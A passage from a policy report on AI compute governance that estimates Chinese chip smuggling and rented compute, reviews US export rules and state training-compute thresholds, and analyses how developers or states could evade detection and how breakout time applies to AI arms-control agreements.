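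Smuggling therefore increased China's compute by half. The increase is about a quarter at the low end of Epoch AI's interval and more than 100% at the high end. If China's stock from other sources were doubling every year, it would take about seven months to grow by half, so smuggling would have shortened the delay from export controls by about that long.

The one-third share leaves out rented compute, which Epoch AI did not count. Adding ChinaTalk's estimate of about a million rented H100e to the total would lower the smuggled share to a little over a fifth.

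Two other public estimates are lower but well within Epoch AI's range. CNAS's *Countering AI Chip Smuggling Has Become a National Security Priority* (2025) estimated that about 140,000 chips were smuggled in 2024, with a range from 10,000 to several hundred thousand. At the median, those chips made up 10% of the training compute China acquired that year. ChinaTalk used the CNAS figure, counted each chip as one H100, and added 312,000 H100e for 2025. Epoch AI converted the CNAS estimate to fewer H100e because about a third of the chips were A100s, an older and slower model.

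| H100e smuggled (90% range) | CNAS | ChinaTalk | Epoch AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 103,000 (13,000–599,000) | uses the CNAS figure | 159,000 (64,000–419,000) |
| 2025 | no estimate | 312,000 (176,000–565,000) | 480,000 (189,000–1.3 million) |
| Both years | no estimate | 452,000 (194,000–1.3 million) | 663,000 (294,000–1.6 million) |

The agreement is weaker evidence than it looks, because ChinaTalk built on the CNAS estimate and Epoch AI borrowed from the CNAS model for its resale calculation. A single new case can also change the result. ChinaTalk's median for 2025 was 240,000 H100e before the Supermicro charges became public, and they raised it by 30%. Grunewald, who co-wrote the CNAS estimate, has since pointed to a report in The Information that a former Megaspeed executive helped move about 240,000 banned Nvidia chips into China. That is more than Epoch AI's 12 cases combined,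 although some of the chips may be the same.

### Megaspeed and what an audit can establish

Megaspeed shows how hard it is to settle even one case. The company bought Nvidia servers, installed them in South-East Asian data centres and rented them to Alibaba and other Chinese firms. Grunewald reports that it imported at least 136,000 Nvidia chips, worth at least $4.6 billion, between 2023 and November 2025. When Nvidia audited the company in late 2025 at the US government's request, it found about 86,000 of the chips but did not find the other 50,000, or 37% of the total.

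Nvidia later said it had visited more Megaspeed warehouses and identified "substantially" all of the chips, though it did not say how many it found there. Its chief executive, Jensen Huang, said Nvidia had "counted every one". But Nvidia told US officials it had visited eight data centre operators, and two of them said they did not have Megaspeed's servers. Megaspeed denies smuggling chips.

The first audit showed only that Nvidia could not find the chips. They might have been in China, in a warehouse nobody had visited, or in another customer's building. The second result is better evidence for Megaspeed, but its strength depends on details Nvidia has not published. If inspectors checked every serial number on one day, they could show that all the chips were present, but if they visited the warehouses one after another over several weeks, they may have counted the same servers twice. Neither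 method would show where the chips were the month before or after.

A chipmaker's sales records may also miss chips that reach a buyer through other customers. Nvidia told the Financial Times that it stopped selling to Megaspeed in June 2025, although the government had never formally warned it about the company (Gioino, 2026, *‘Troubling and potentially telling’*). Commerce Department investigators had asked for Nvidia's Megaspeed sales records a month earlier. Yet Megaspeed reportedly kept receiving chips from other Nvidia customers (McGuire, 2026, *After Jensen Huang’s Testimony, Can Washington Stop AI Chip Smuggling?*). Chris McGuire, a fellow at the Council on Foreign Relations, adds that Megaspeed became a certified Nvidia cloud provider in November 2023, four days after a new Singaporean company took ownership of it. Washington had banned sales to Chinese-headquartered firms anywhere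 in the world three weeks before the transfer, and C4ADS found that some of Megaspeed's ultimate owners may have ties to China.

Congress questioned Nvidia's Jensen Huang twice in the first week of December 2026 but did not establish how many chips had been diverted. In a closed interview with two House committees, he could not recall or did not know how many chips Nvidia had sold to Megaspeed, according to the Republican majority's summary. Before the Senate Banking Committee on 3 December, he conceded that smugglers were moving computers with Nvidia chips into China. He said in his written testimony, *Statement of Jensen Huang* (2026), that he had not believed Megaspeed was diverting chips and that Nvidia would continue to investigate.

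Senator Elizabeth Warren told the same hearing that Megaspeed's chips were reportedly turning up in a data centre project in Shanghai, according to a transcript in Decoding Fox News's *An Edit of Jensen Huang Testimony* (2026). If true, that would contradict Nvidia's count. A Justice Department official said that day that the department had no evidence of wrongdoing by Huang or Nvidia (Mollman and Feldman, *Jensen Huang hearing*, 2026). The committee wants to hear from Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick on 17 December and has authorised a subpoena in case he does not appear.

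Where the missing chips are matters less to the compute ratio than to a criminal case. They count as smuggled compute if they are in China and as rented compute if they are in Malaysia and Chinese firms rent them, but the total in the denominator is the same. An audit that found every chip outside China would clear Megaspeed of smuggling, but it wouldn't show that the controls had kept the compute from Chinese firms.

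### Rented compute and the November 2026 rule

Renting, the largest of ChinaTalk's four sources, was generally legal until recently, provided that neither the chips' owner nor its ultimate parent company was headquartered in China. At the December hearing, the committee's chairman, Senator Tim Scott, cited reports that Chinese developers were using advanced American chips remotely in Singapore, Malaysia and Thailand (Hendrix, 2026, *Transcript of Nvidia CEO Jensen Huang's Testimony Before the Senate Banking Committee*).

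The US Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect on 19 November 2026. It requires exporters to get a licence if they know that a chip will go to a data centre that provides "significant" compute to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in China, Macau or other countries under a US arms embargo. A data centre that begins such a service after buying its chips also needs a licence. Officials decide applications case by case.

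Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), an analysis by a law firm, gives the definition of "significant". The threshold is 12 million units of total processing performance, or TPP. A chip's TPP is its peak speed in trillions of operations per second, multiplied by the length in bits of the numbers it works on. An H100 has a speed of about 1,000 on 16-bit numbers, so its TPP is about 16,000, and

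12,000,000 ÷ 16,000 = 750 H100s.

A data centre may therefore supply Chinese companies with up to about 750 H100s, or 300 of Nvidia's newer B200s, without triggering this licence requirement. At 40% utilisation, a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP would take a little over a year on 750 H100s, which are less than 1% of the chips in a typical frontier system.

This is a tolerance written into law, but it limits the size of a cluster rather than China's total compute. The threshold applies to a single data centre or to a group of linked ones that share work and data over a network as a unified whole. A hundred unlinked sites could each rent out 700 H100e, or 70,000 in total, without any of them reaching the limit. Replacing all the rented compute in ChinaTalk's estimate this way would take nearly 1,500 sites, which would be slow and expensive. Morrison Foerster advises operators with several sites to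 check whether regulators would treat them as linked.

The rule also exempts commercial recommender systems, such as those that choose products for online shoppers. Counting the chips in a data centre does not show whether they are used to recommend products or train a model, so the exemption depends on honest customers or much closer monitoring. The rule extends licensing to most exports of advanced chips to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, where the bureau sees a high risk of diversion. Companies with a US parent can avoid that requirement if they report their shipments.

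It is too early to measure the effect. Data centres that already served Chinese companies have 90 days from 19 November to obtain a licence, and the public can comment until 19 January 2027. But the effect could be large. By ChinaTalk's medians, halving China's rented compute would raise the ratio from about 6 to 7.4, while ending all smuggling would raise it to 7.2.

### The Chip Security Act

Congress is close to passing the Chip Security Act. On 3 December, Tim Scott endorsed adding it and two other chip bills to the annual defence bill. This was his first public sign of support, according to the Politico report in Political Wire's *Tim Scott Endorses Chip Measures for Defense Bill* (2026). Faisal (2026) reports in *US Congress Moves to Ban Blackwell Chip Sales to China* that his was the last approval the three bills needed to join the package. On 5 December, McGuire expected Congress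 to pass all three by the end of the year, but none was yet law.

The bills affect different terms of the ratio. The AI Overwatch Act would restrict legal imports by banning sales of Nvidia's Blackwell chips to China for at least 18 months, and it also covers remote access. The MATCH Act would limit China's domestic production by restricting sales and servicing of chipmaking equipment. The Chip Security Act's location requirement targets smuggled chips.

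The act leaves the method of verification open. Newsroom America lists inspections, company statements and location signals from the chips as options in the draft. The version the House Foreign Affairs Committee passed in March 2026 gives the Commerce Department up to a year after enactment to impose a requirement. It also requires verification to be reliable only "to the maximum extent practicable".

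The choice of method will largely determine how much leakage the law can catch. The blogger Laiba Rehman, who disclaims any legal expertise, points out that "periodic" audits would satisfy the committee's text. Rehman (2026) argues in *Basic Problems With the Chip Security Act* that inspections should be random or at very short notice, because owners who know the date can move chips before the inspectors arrive. The point is sound, and a company with missing chips could also borrow some for the day of the audit. Location signals would be harder to fake, although CSET considers signal-delay checks useful mainly for generating leads. None of these methods would recover chips already in China.

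### Whether the controls have failed

CNAS concluded in 2025 that smuggling was probably large enough to significantly undermine the controls. In a more recent assessment that also counts rented chips, Grunewald estimates that smuggled and rented chips together probably make up almost half of China's AI compute, nearly doubling what it would otherwise have had. In ChinaTalk's median estimates, the share is slightly above half. Without smuggled and rented chips, the ratio in its estimate would be about 12.6 instead of 6.

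McGuire concludes that the government should enforce the controls better. He sees at least a "massive compliance failure" at Nvidia and objects to leaving enforcement to private companies. He wants investigators to establish exactly how many chips went to each data centre, because the policy response depends on it. He considers the November rule a positive step and still thinks the American lead is worth protecting.

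Nvidia says it has complied with the law and that no company can stop smuggling alone. Huang also defines success differently, writing in his testimony that America should get the most advanced chips first and have more of them than any other country. Any ratio above 1 would meet the quantity part of that standard. By ChinaTalk's figures, China could smuggle more than 14 million H100e before its total matched everyone else's. Huang still calls diversion unacceptable.

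Huang's broader criticism is that the controls may sacrifice some of America's commercial strength, which the ratio does not measure. He believes the United States is best served when the world builds its AI on American technology, and he told senators that older American chips should be allowed to compete abroad. Senator Katie Britt called that position "totally unacceptable". Huang thinks a legal sale to China strengthens the United States commercially, but the formula counts it only as an increase in China's compute. Someone can therefore accept every estimate above and still reject a high target ratio.

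The evidence on Chinese chips supports both sides. CNAS counted 22 notable models built exclusively in China by 2025 whose training hardware was public. Only two used Chinese chips. This suggests that Nvidia's chips are more useful to Chinese developers than their peak speed alone would indicate, which makes leakage more harmful. It also shows how strong the demand is that Huang wants American companies to meet.

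The smuggled share can mislead because it rises when stricter controls cut legal imports. If China had made none of its legal imports and smuggled the same number of chips, the smuggled share in ChinaTalk's estimate would rise from 16% to 19%, but China would have 460,000 fewer H100e and the United States would be further ahead. A high share is evidence that smuggling matters to China, but judging whether the controls have preserved a US lead requires the ratio between US and Chinese compute.

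By that measure, the present leakage has weakened the controls but not defeated them. China still has far less compute than its rivals, and it would have more if it could buy freely. The estimates are too uncertain for a firmer verdict. Across ChinaTalk's range for China's total, the ratio could be anywhere from about 3 to 10. The controls would clearly meet a target of 2 and miss a target of 12, but nobody outside government can say whether they would meet a target of 5 or 7.

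### Large clusters and scattered chips

The ratio counts every H100e equally, but a chip's usefulness depends on how it is connected to others. A cluster of 10,000 well-linked H100s could finish a training run of 10²⁵ FLOP in about 29 days. If the same chips were split evenly among 100 buyers who could not pool them, each buyer would need almost eight years. A leak of 10,000 chips is therefore serious for frontier training if they end up in one large cluster, but they are almost useless for that purpose if they are scattered.

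Scattered chips can still run finished models and small experiments that need only a few machines. Moving this work onto smuggled chips frees a company's larger clusters for training. Scattered leakage can therefore contribute indirectly to frontier training, although the amount of suitable work the company has to move limits the gain.

Reports of the trade describe both small purchases and very large ones. C4ADS found Chinese universities and research institutes buying 56 restricted chips over about six months, and traced 50 diverted shipments worth $13.4 million in total. One vendor told the New York Times that companies ordered 200 to 300 chips from him at a time, and another described a single order of 2,000. The Supermicro case alone makes up half of the compute in Epoch AI's list of smuggling allegations. Large cases probably attract more investigation, so the list may exaggerate their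 share of all smuggling.

Small purchases can be combined into a large cluster. Grunewald cites Chinese financing documents that describe Moonshot AI, the developer of the Kimi models, renting banned Nvidia servers inside China. According to the documents, the servers belong to a drone distributor that bought them from a subsidiary of an online liquor seller. Moonshot disputes the documents. If they are accurate, obscure middlemen can assemble hardware for one of the country's leading AI companies, and the size of each middleman's order is a poor guide to the size of the final cluster.

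ChinaTalk questions how many smuggled chips work in large clusters, because these clusters need constant repairs and Nvidia would not service smuggled chips. Other engineers may be able to do the repairs. ChinaTalk's suggestion that distance makes rented chips unsuitable for large training runs is weaker, because the chips in a training run need fast links to one another rather than to the customer. A Chinese company could run the whole job inside one Malaysian data centre.

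For these reasons, it makes sense to add a limit on cluster size, such as the one in the November rule, to a limit on the total. A cluster limit focuses on the compute that matters most for frontier models. Large diversions can also leave obvious signs. According to Grunewald, a Bangkok company in the Supermicro case reportedly received servers that would need more than 100 megawatts of data centre capacity, in a country with only a few hundred megawatts in total.

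## Domestic licensing: how much compute can slip under a threshold

Export controls can work despite a steady leak of chips because they target the ratio of compute between two countries. A domestic rule on large training runs is instead meant to let a government know about every model trained above a set size and make sure that someone checks it for dangerous abilities. One developer that secretly trains such a model defeats that purpose, however much compute everyone else reports. About 32,000 H100s can complete a run of 10²⁶ FLOP in 90 days. That is roughly 0.2% of the world's stock in January 2026, so a regulator that could account for 99.7% of all chips might still miss the run.

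### The thresholds in December 2026

The EU's AI Act has the lowest threshold of the main laws, at 10²⁵ FLOP. Once a model crosses it, the developer must notify the AI Office, evaluate the model, reduce its risks, track serious incidents and protect it against theft. *Defending Compute Thresholds Against Legal Loopholes* (Pistillo and Villalobos, 2025) notes that the two-week notification period can start before the training run ends, because it also starts once a developer knows that a model will cross the threshold. Developers book their compute well in advance, so they usually know early.

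American states have set a threshold ten times higher. The California Legislature's *Senate Bill No. 53* (2025) covers general-purpose models trained with more than 10²⁶ operations. The New York State Senate's *An Act to amend the general business law* (2026), which contains the final version of the state's RAISE Act, uses the same definition and takes effect on 1 January 2027. Illinois enacted its own law in July 2026. Davis Wright Tremaine's *Illinois Enacts Frontier AI Safety Law* (2026) describes the three laws as substantially harmonised and as a national standard in practice, because developers of frontier models operate in all three states.

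| Rule | Threshold | Main duties | Permission needed to train? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10²⁵ FLOP | Notify the AI Office; evaluate the model and reduce its risks | No |
| California | 10²⁶ | Publish a report on release; large developers also publish a safety framework | No |
| New York, from 2027 | 10²⁶ | As in California, plus a statement of ownership | No |
| Illinois, from 2027 | Harmonised with California and New York | Registration; independent audits from 2028 | Registration, not approval of each run |
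| US federal law | None | None tied to a compute threshold | No |

None of these rules is a licence in the strict sense. Illinois comes closest, because large developers apparently have to register before developing, deploying or operating a frontier model (Clark Hill). At the federal level, President Biden's Executive Order 14110 required developers to report runs above 10²⁶ operations, but President Trump revoked it in January 2025. The executive order of June 2026 disclaimed any licensing requirement. A bipartisan discussion draft in Congress, the "Great American AI Act", would create federal licences for the auditors that check large developers, not for the models (DLA Piper, 2026).

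California's law requires a developer to publish a report when it releases a model, not when it trains one. Companies with more than $500 million in annual revenue must also send the state regular summaries of the risks from models they use internally. A smaller company that trained a model above the threshold and kept it for its own use would not have to file any routine reports.

All of these rules depend on the developer's own count of its compute. Illinois's new audits will be the first that any American state has required, and Wilson Sonsini reports that auditors must get all the materials they reasonably need. But only companies that already count as large frontier developers have to hire an auditor, so a company could avoid the audit by falsely reporting its largest run as 9 × 10²⁵ operations, below the threshold. From January 2027, California's Department of Technology must review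 the state's definitions every year, with the aim of making them verifiable by someone other than the developer.

### How many chips one company could hide

The smallest number of H100e that can complete a run of F operations in d days is

N = F / (3.5 × 10¹⁹ × d).

A company with fewer than N unreported chips cannot finish the run in that time, so N is also the limit on how many unreported chips a regulator can tolerate. The table again uses 40% utilisation.

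| Time allowed for the run | 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁶ FLOP |
|---|---|---|
| 30 days | 9,600 H100e | 96,000 H100e |
| 90 days | 3,200 | 32,000 |
| 1 year | 790 | 7,900 |
| 18 months | 530 | 5,300 |

Giving the company a year instead of 90 days cuts the number of undetected chips a regulator can tolerate by three quarters. A careful regulator would set the limit lower still, because at 50% utilisation 6,300 chips could complete the 10²⁶-operation run in a year. California and New York count operations regardless of precision, so the company could also train with 8-bit numbers, which an H100 processes about twice as fast. It would then need 4,000 chips at 40% utilisation.

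Which row applies depends on how long an evader would wait for a training run to finish. *Detecting Compute Structuring in AI Governance is Likely Feasible* (Seferis and Fist, 2026) puts a typical frontier run at about 100 days and assumes that no developer would accept more than about 18 months. It would treat a rule as effective if evaders needed three years or more, since the state of the art would have moved on by then.

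A slow run also gives the regulator more time to discover it. If the chance of discovery is 10% a month, a three-month run has a 27% chance of being discovered before it ends, and a twelve-month run has a 72% chance. In practice the gap would probably be smaller, because the twelve-month run needs only 7,900 chips instead of 32,000, and using less electricity and fewer staff would lower its monthly chance of discovery.

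A reporting rule for data centres based only on size can miss such a cluster entirely. Ansari recounts that Executive Order 14110 required cloud providers to report clusters that had fast internal networks and were capable of more than 10²⁰ operations per second, or about 100,000 H100s at peak speed. A cluster just below the limit could have completed a run of 10²⁶ operations in about a month, and one a third of that size could have done it within three months.

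Large developers may not need hidden chips to conceal a run at the 10²⁶ threshold. A company with 100,000 declared H100s can perform about 1.3 × 10²⁷ operations a year, so the run would use only 8% of its capacity. The company could describe the work as small experiments or as running finished models for customers, and a regulator that knew only the number of chips could not rule this out. Annual output also depends on utilisation. It would be 0.95 × 10²⁷ operations at 30% utilisation and 1.58 × 10²⁷ at 50%, a difference large enough for six runs at the threshold. For companies of this size, the regulator also has to check what the chips are doing.

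### What counts as one run

A developer can also stay below a threshold without hiding anything, if the law leaves some of the compute out of the total. Developers first train a model on a very large body of data (pre-training), then adjust it with smaller, more specialised sets (fine-tuning), and may use other models to write some of the training material. The EU's rules count all of this compute when its purpose is to make the model more capable before release. The definitions in California and New York include fine-tuning, reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) and other material changes, but do not mention the compute used to generate data. Suppose a developer uses 8 × 10²⁵ operations for training and 3 × 10²⁵ to generate the data. The model exceeds a threshold of 10²⁶ if both count, but not if only training does.

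Pistillo and Villalobos analysed four techniques that raise a model's abilities without adding much to the compute that a threshold measures. For fine-tuning, they recommended a cut-off. Most fine-tuning costs less than 1% of pre-training, and a rule that counted every instance would be impractical to enforce. The model-sharing site Hugging Face alone listed more than 80,000 modified versions of Meta's Llama models at the end of 2024. The two authors looked for the smallest amount of extra training that reliably makes a model better. In published experiments, a model's error fell roughly in proportion to compute raised to the power −0.15, and a 2% fall was enough to stand out from random variation. The extra compute required is

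0.98^(−1/0.15) ≈ 1.144,

or about 14.4%. They rounded this up and proposed that fine-tuning should count once it exceeds 15% of the original training compute, whether the developer does it in one step or several.

That proposal was a response to Executive Order 14110, which did not say whether fine-tuning counted. California's earlier Senate Bill 1047, which the governor vetoed in 2024, would have counted fine-tuning only if the starting model was already above 10²⁶. A developer could have started just below the threshold and added as much training as it liked. Current laws in California and New York prevent this by adding the compute used for later changes to that of the original run, with no minimum.

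It is harder to decide how to count a distilled model, which is trained on the outputs of a stronger model. Distillation can save a great deal of compute, and Pistillo and Villalobos recommend that regulators allow for savings of up to about a factor of ten. With a tenfold saving, a distilled model trained with 10²⁵ operations could match one trained from scratch with 10²⁶, and 3,200 chips could do in 90 days what would otherwise take 32,000. New York's original bill covered models distilled from a frontier model at a compute cost above $5 million, according to Hunton's *New York Passes the Responsible AI Safety and Education Act*. The definition in the amended law does not mention distillation.

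Another technique, model expansion, enlarges an existing model instead of training a new one from scratch. The two authors estimate that this cuts training compute by 20–76%. With a 76% cut, 7,700 chips would be enough for the 90-day run. A developer can also run a finished model for longer on each question. The two authors estimate that using 100 to 1,000 times more compute to answer questions can usually replace about 99% of the training compute, and none of the thresholds covers this extra compute.

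These savings are rough, because they come from experiments designed for other purposes. A distilled model trained with less compute than the threshold breaks no law, so a regulator that perfectly enforced the legal limit would still miss it. If the aim is to supervise every model above a certain level of ability, then for developers who build on existing models, Q* is below the legal threshold, and more efficient training methods will lower it further.

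### Splitting work among providers

A developer could divide a training run among several cloud accounts or companies so that each job looks modest. Seferis and Fist call this "compute structuring", the AI equivalent of splitting a large bank deposit into several small ones to avoid an automatic report. The parts could run one after another, or at the same time if the training method needs little communication between sites. A developer could also try to pass off training as another kind of work.

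The law can treat the parts of a split training run as one run, because the thresholds apply to the model, not to each purchase of compute. The thresholds are harder to apply when different companies split the work. California defines a frontier developer as a person that has used, or intends to use, more than 10²⁶ operations on a model. If one company did 60% of that and a second company continued the training with another 60%, the model would be over the limit, but on a literal reading neither company would be a frontier developer. New York's definition of a person includes a group "acting in concert", which would cover the two companies if they had planned it together.

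Enforcing a threshold depends on detecting AI training, which software can often do from power use, network traffic and chip activity. Ansari cites classifiers that were 95% accurate across ten kinds of model. But those tests involved cooperative users, and nobody has systematically tested the classifiers against deliberate disguise. Accuracy also falls when a developer spreads training over several providers. If a provider ran 10,000 large jobs that were not training and the software misjudged 5% of them, investigators would have 500 false alarms to check.

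RAND researchers Moon, Vedula and colleagues studied these gaps in 2025 with a game-theoretic model, which analyses how each side would respond to the other's best strategy. Ansari reports two of their findings. The first is that the mix of arithmetic instructions can help distinguish AI work from other computing. The second is that customer checks do not depend on a compute threshold, because they require information about who the user is and what the user intends. This matters for split runs, because all the parts of a run serve the same developer, however small each part is.

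### Customer checks and shared records

Banks must verify who their customers are under "know your customer" rules. A similar rule for cloud providers would require them to find out who owns and controls a company that rents a large number of chips, and what it wants them for. Providers already hold most of the relevant technical data for billing, including the type of chip, the number of hours and the network layout. Under one proposal that Ansari describes, they would add up each customer's chip-hours and issue warnings at set fractions of the legal threshold, without looking at the customer's code or data.

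Each provider sees only its own part of a run, so the records have to be combined. Suppose the threshold is F operations and a customer could split a run across k providers. If each provider reports any customer that reaches r operations, the customer can use almost k × r before anyone reports it. For every run that reaches F to be reported, r must be no larger than F / k. With ten providers and a threshold of 10²⁶, each would have to report at 10²⁵, or about 3,200 H100s for 90 days, which is more than most customers rent. With the EU's threshold of 10²⁵, each would have to report at 10²⁴, or about 80 H100s for a year, and the reports would include many ordinary businesses. The providers would also have to keep counting for as long as a developer might spread out the work.

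Seferis and Fist judge that regulators could probably detect split runs under such a system. Their conclusion depends on fewer than ten providers being capable of frontier training, and on providers checking their customers and reporting large jobs to one another or to a central body. They suggest using customer codes instead of names in the reports to protect privacy. Each customer would need the same code at every provider, and the codes would have to link subsidiaries to their owners, or a developer could open each account through a different company.

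The United States does not have such a system. CNAS (2026) found that American cloud providers have no binding duty to verify their customers or to share customer information with the government, though many probably collect some of it. The Remote Access Security Act, a bill that the Carnegie Endowment (2026) analysed in May, could lead to mandatory checks on whether customers are barred from using American chips. Such checks would mainly help export controls, because a domestic developer that isn't barred would pass them however large its run.

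Customer checks also miss companies that own their data centres, as many of the largest developers do. Large payments pass through banks that can report them, but a company training on its own chips has no outside provider to report it. A regulator would need its own access to the company's records, or evidence from electricity suppliers, chip sellers and staff.

### Deterrence by penalty

These gaps are less serious for a domestic regulator because it has power over the companies it watches. Shavit (2023), in *What does it take to catch a Chinchilla?*, assumes a developer that might gain from breaking the rules but will do so only if it can still appear to comply. Governments can impose civil and criminal penalties on such a company and require it to keep records that prove what it did, so a moderate chance of detection may be enough to deter it.

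Employees make large secrets risky. If 50 people knew about an illegal run and each had an independent 2% chance of reporting it, the chance that at least one would do so is

1 − 0.98⁵⁰ ≈ 64%.

With 200 people it would be 98%. These figures are probably too high, because colleagues influence one another and a company can limit who knows all the facts. California bars frontier developers from punishing staff for reporting violations if their job is to assess or manage safety risks, and courts can award these staff legal fees. Other employees can rely on the state's general whistleblower law. Large developers must also provide an anonymous internal reporting channel.

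The weak part of these laws is their fines, which are small compared with the cost of training. California's maximum is $1 million per violation, and it applies only to developers with more than $500 million in revenue. Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* reports that an amendment cut New York's maximum fine from $10 million to $1 million, and from $30 million to $3 million for repeat violations. New York also fines large developers $1,000 a day for failing to file a statement of who owns them, according to Wiley's *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models* (2026). Pistillo and Villalobos estimate that training a model with 10²⁶ operations costs about $100 million, so a $1 million fine would add about 1%.

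The deterrence formula from earlier, p > G / (G + L), shows how much this matters. Suppose a company would gain $20 million by avoiding the cost and delay of compliance. If the only penalty were a $1 million fine, the chance of detection would have to exceed 95% to deter it. If the company would also lose $180 million through cancelled contracts, lawsuits and lost investor confidence, a 10% chance would be enough. Deterrence under the American state laws therefore depends mainly on how customers, courts and investors would react to a violation. A company that sells to banks and governments has a lot to lose from those reactions, so there is good reason to accept lower assurance for established developers than for a rival state.

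The argument fails for a company that expects a decisive gain. If the secret model were worth $2 billion to its developer, deterring it with the same $181 million in losses would require a detection probability of about 92%. Raising the fine has limited effect, because a company cannot lose more than it has. A detection probability below 95% would not deter a start-up with $50 million in assets and a chance at $1 billion. The number of such companies may grow. *The Economics of AI Counterproliferation* (Sytsma, 2026) argues that once someone has demonstrated a frontier capability, the cost of reproducing it tends to fall, and more actors then find it worth acquiring.

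A company can also move its training abroad. New York's law covers models developed, deployed or operating in the state, so the company would still have to comply if it wanted customers there. That is a strong incentive for companies that depend on the American market, but not for one that sells elsewhere or keeps the model for its own use. Heavier penalties may even encourage such a company to leave, whereas better detection makes cheating less attractive without adding much to the costs of companies that comply. Once a company has left, the regulator can no longer search its offices or protect its whistleblowers, and needs the host government's help.

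## Arms-control agreements: how hidden compute shortens breakout time

A government can search a company's offices at home, but it has no such power over a rival state. If the rival secretly breaks an arms-control agreement, the other side has to discover the violation and respond before the rival gains a decisive advantage. Breakout time is how long a party needs to reach the forbidden result after deciding to break the agreement. Hidden chips shorten it, so an agreement can tolerate undetected compute only up to the amount that still leaves the other side enough time to act.

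### The one-year target in the Iran deal

Breakout time became a familiar idea through the Joint Comprehensive Plan of Action, the 2015 agreement that limited Iran's nuclear programme. It meant the time Iran would need to enrich enough uranium for one bomb, which was a matter of weeks when negotiations began. American negotiators had instructions to extend it to one year and keep it there for a decade or more, according to Defense One's *How Quickly Could Iran Get a Nuclear Bomb?* (2020).

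Centrifuges enrich uranium by spinning it as a gas, which raises the share of uranium-235. The US think tank JINSA (2022) lists four factors that set Iran's breakout time: the size of the enriched stockpile, its enrichment level, and the number and efficiency of the centrifuges. The stockpile determines how much enrichment work remains, and the centrifuges determine how fast Iran can do it.

Analysts measure the work in separative work units. The Washington Institute for Near East Policy, another think tank, estimates that turning natural uranium into enough material for one bomb takes about 5,000 units. Iran's first-generation centrifuges each performed 0.75 to 1 unit a year. At the higher rate, the 9,000 machines that Iran was running would have needed six to seven months. The deal let Iran enrich uranium with only 5,060, so the time became

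5,000 ÷ 5,060 ≈ 0.99 years.

An analysis from Brookings also considered one unit per machine a reasonable average and found it consistent with the Obama administration's one-year estimate.

A stockpile of partly enriched uranium shortens breakout time, because Iran would already have done part of the enrichment. Before the deal, Iran had enough low-enriched uranium for half a dozen weapons if enriched further, according to the Arms Control Association's *The Limits of Breakout Estimates in Assessing Iran's Nuclear Program*. The deal capped the stockpile at the equivalent of 300 kg of uranium gas enriched to 3.67%, which is far too little for one weapon. Negotiators could trade the stockpile limit against the centrifuge limit, because allowing more material but fewer centrifuges can leave breakout time unchanged, as Defense One explains.

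The estimate also depends on how much uranium a bomb requires. The Washington Institute used about 27 kg of weapons-grade uranium, while JINSA uses 20 kg as the minimum. At 20 kg, 5,060 centrifuges would need about nine months instead of twelve.

The one-year figure covered only the centrifuges that inspectors knew about. During the negotiations, FPRI (2015), a foreign-policy institute, objected that the administration did not seem to be demanding inspections invasive enough to rule out a large number of undeclared centrifuges. This was a reasonable objection, because another 5,060 centrifuges at a secret site would have cut breakout time to about six months. Defense One points out that Iran would need much longer using secret sites alone, but it could have used declared and secret sites together. The final deal therefore added monitoring to detect a covert programme quickly, as the Arms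 Control Association's *Appendix D* describes. JINSA's *If Time Runs Out Again* (2019) judged that inspectors could probably catch a breakout unless it took only three or four months or Iran carried it out covertly, which some analysts call "sneakout".

The margin would also have shrunk as Iran installed better centrifuges. The Institute for Science and International Security (2016) estimated that breakout time would fall to four months by the deal's thirteenth year. The United States left the deal in 2018, long before then.

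### Breakout time for compute

In an agreement on AI, the operations that a training run still needs correspond to the remaining enrichment work, and chips correspond to centrifuges. A simple illustrative formula is

B = (F − F₀) / (k × (H + M))

- B is the breakout time in days.
- F is the size of the forbidden training run in FLOP.
- F₀ is the part of that run the violator has already completed in secret.
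- k is the daily output of one H100e, about 3.5 × 10¹⁹ FLOP at 40% utilisation.
- H is the hidden stock in H100e.
- M is the number of monitored chips, also in H100e, that the violator seizes and turns to the forbidden run.

The agreement holds if

B > time to detect + time to decide + time to respond.

Detection time runs from the start of the violation until the other side has convincing evidence. Decision time is how long governments take to agree on what the evidence means and what to do about it. Response time runs from that decision until the response stops the violator or cancels its advantage. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) uses a similar condition in an economic model of a pause in AI development, where the delay in detecting cheating plus the delay in responding must be shorter than the time the cheating country needs to catch up with the leader.

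Suppose an agreement forbids training runs of 10²⁷ FLOP, a hundred times the EU's threshold. Breakout time then depends mainly on whether the violator can use its declared chips.

| Chips the violator uses | Time to reach 10²⁷ FLOP |
|---|---|
| 100,000 hidden H100e | about 290 days |
| 1 million seized H100e | about 29 days |
| Both | about 26 days |

If a state used only hidden chips and an intelligence agency found the cluster after 200 days, the agency's government would have about 90 days to decide and respond. Seizing monitored chips is much harder to conceal, because the state would have to expel inspectors or disable their equipment. Detection might take only hours, but the other side would have less than a month to act. That estimate rises to 35 days at 30% utilisation and falls to 21 days at 50%.

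Finding every hidden chip before the breakout began would lengthen the breakout time only from 26 days to 29. Keeping the hidden stock small therefore adds little safety if the state can quickly turn its declared chips to forbidden use. Locks that kept the declared chips unusable for 60 days after the state seized them would raise the breakout time to about 81 days, even with the hidden chips running throughout.

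The violator could also use the two sources in sequence. If it trained in secret on the 100,000 hidden chips for 200 days, it would complete almost 70% of the run. It could then seize the million monitored chips and finish in about eight days, and the first clear warning might come only when it seized them. This assumes that engineers can move a partly finished run to a much larger group of chips without delay and make the chips work together efficiently. Both steps would probably take extra time, but the violator could practise them on a smaller scale beforehand.

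### Limits in published proposals

No agreement between the United States and China limits compute. After a summit in September 2026, the United States announced a bilateral AI dialogue and a channel for AI incidents, according to Axios's *U.S. and China agree to 'super intelligence' dialogue amid AI tensions*. After meeting President Xi in Shenzhen that November, President Trump said they had agreed that AI needed some "joint guardrails" but gave no details, Catherine Thorbecke reported in *The AI arms race has a new front* (December 2026).

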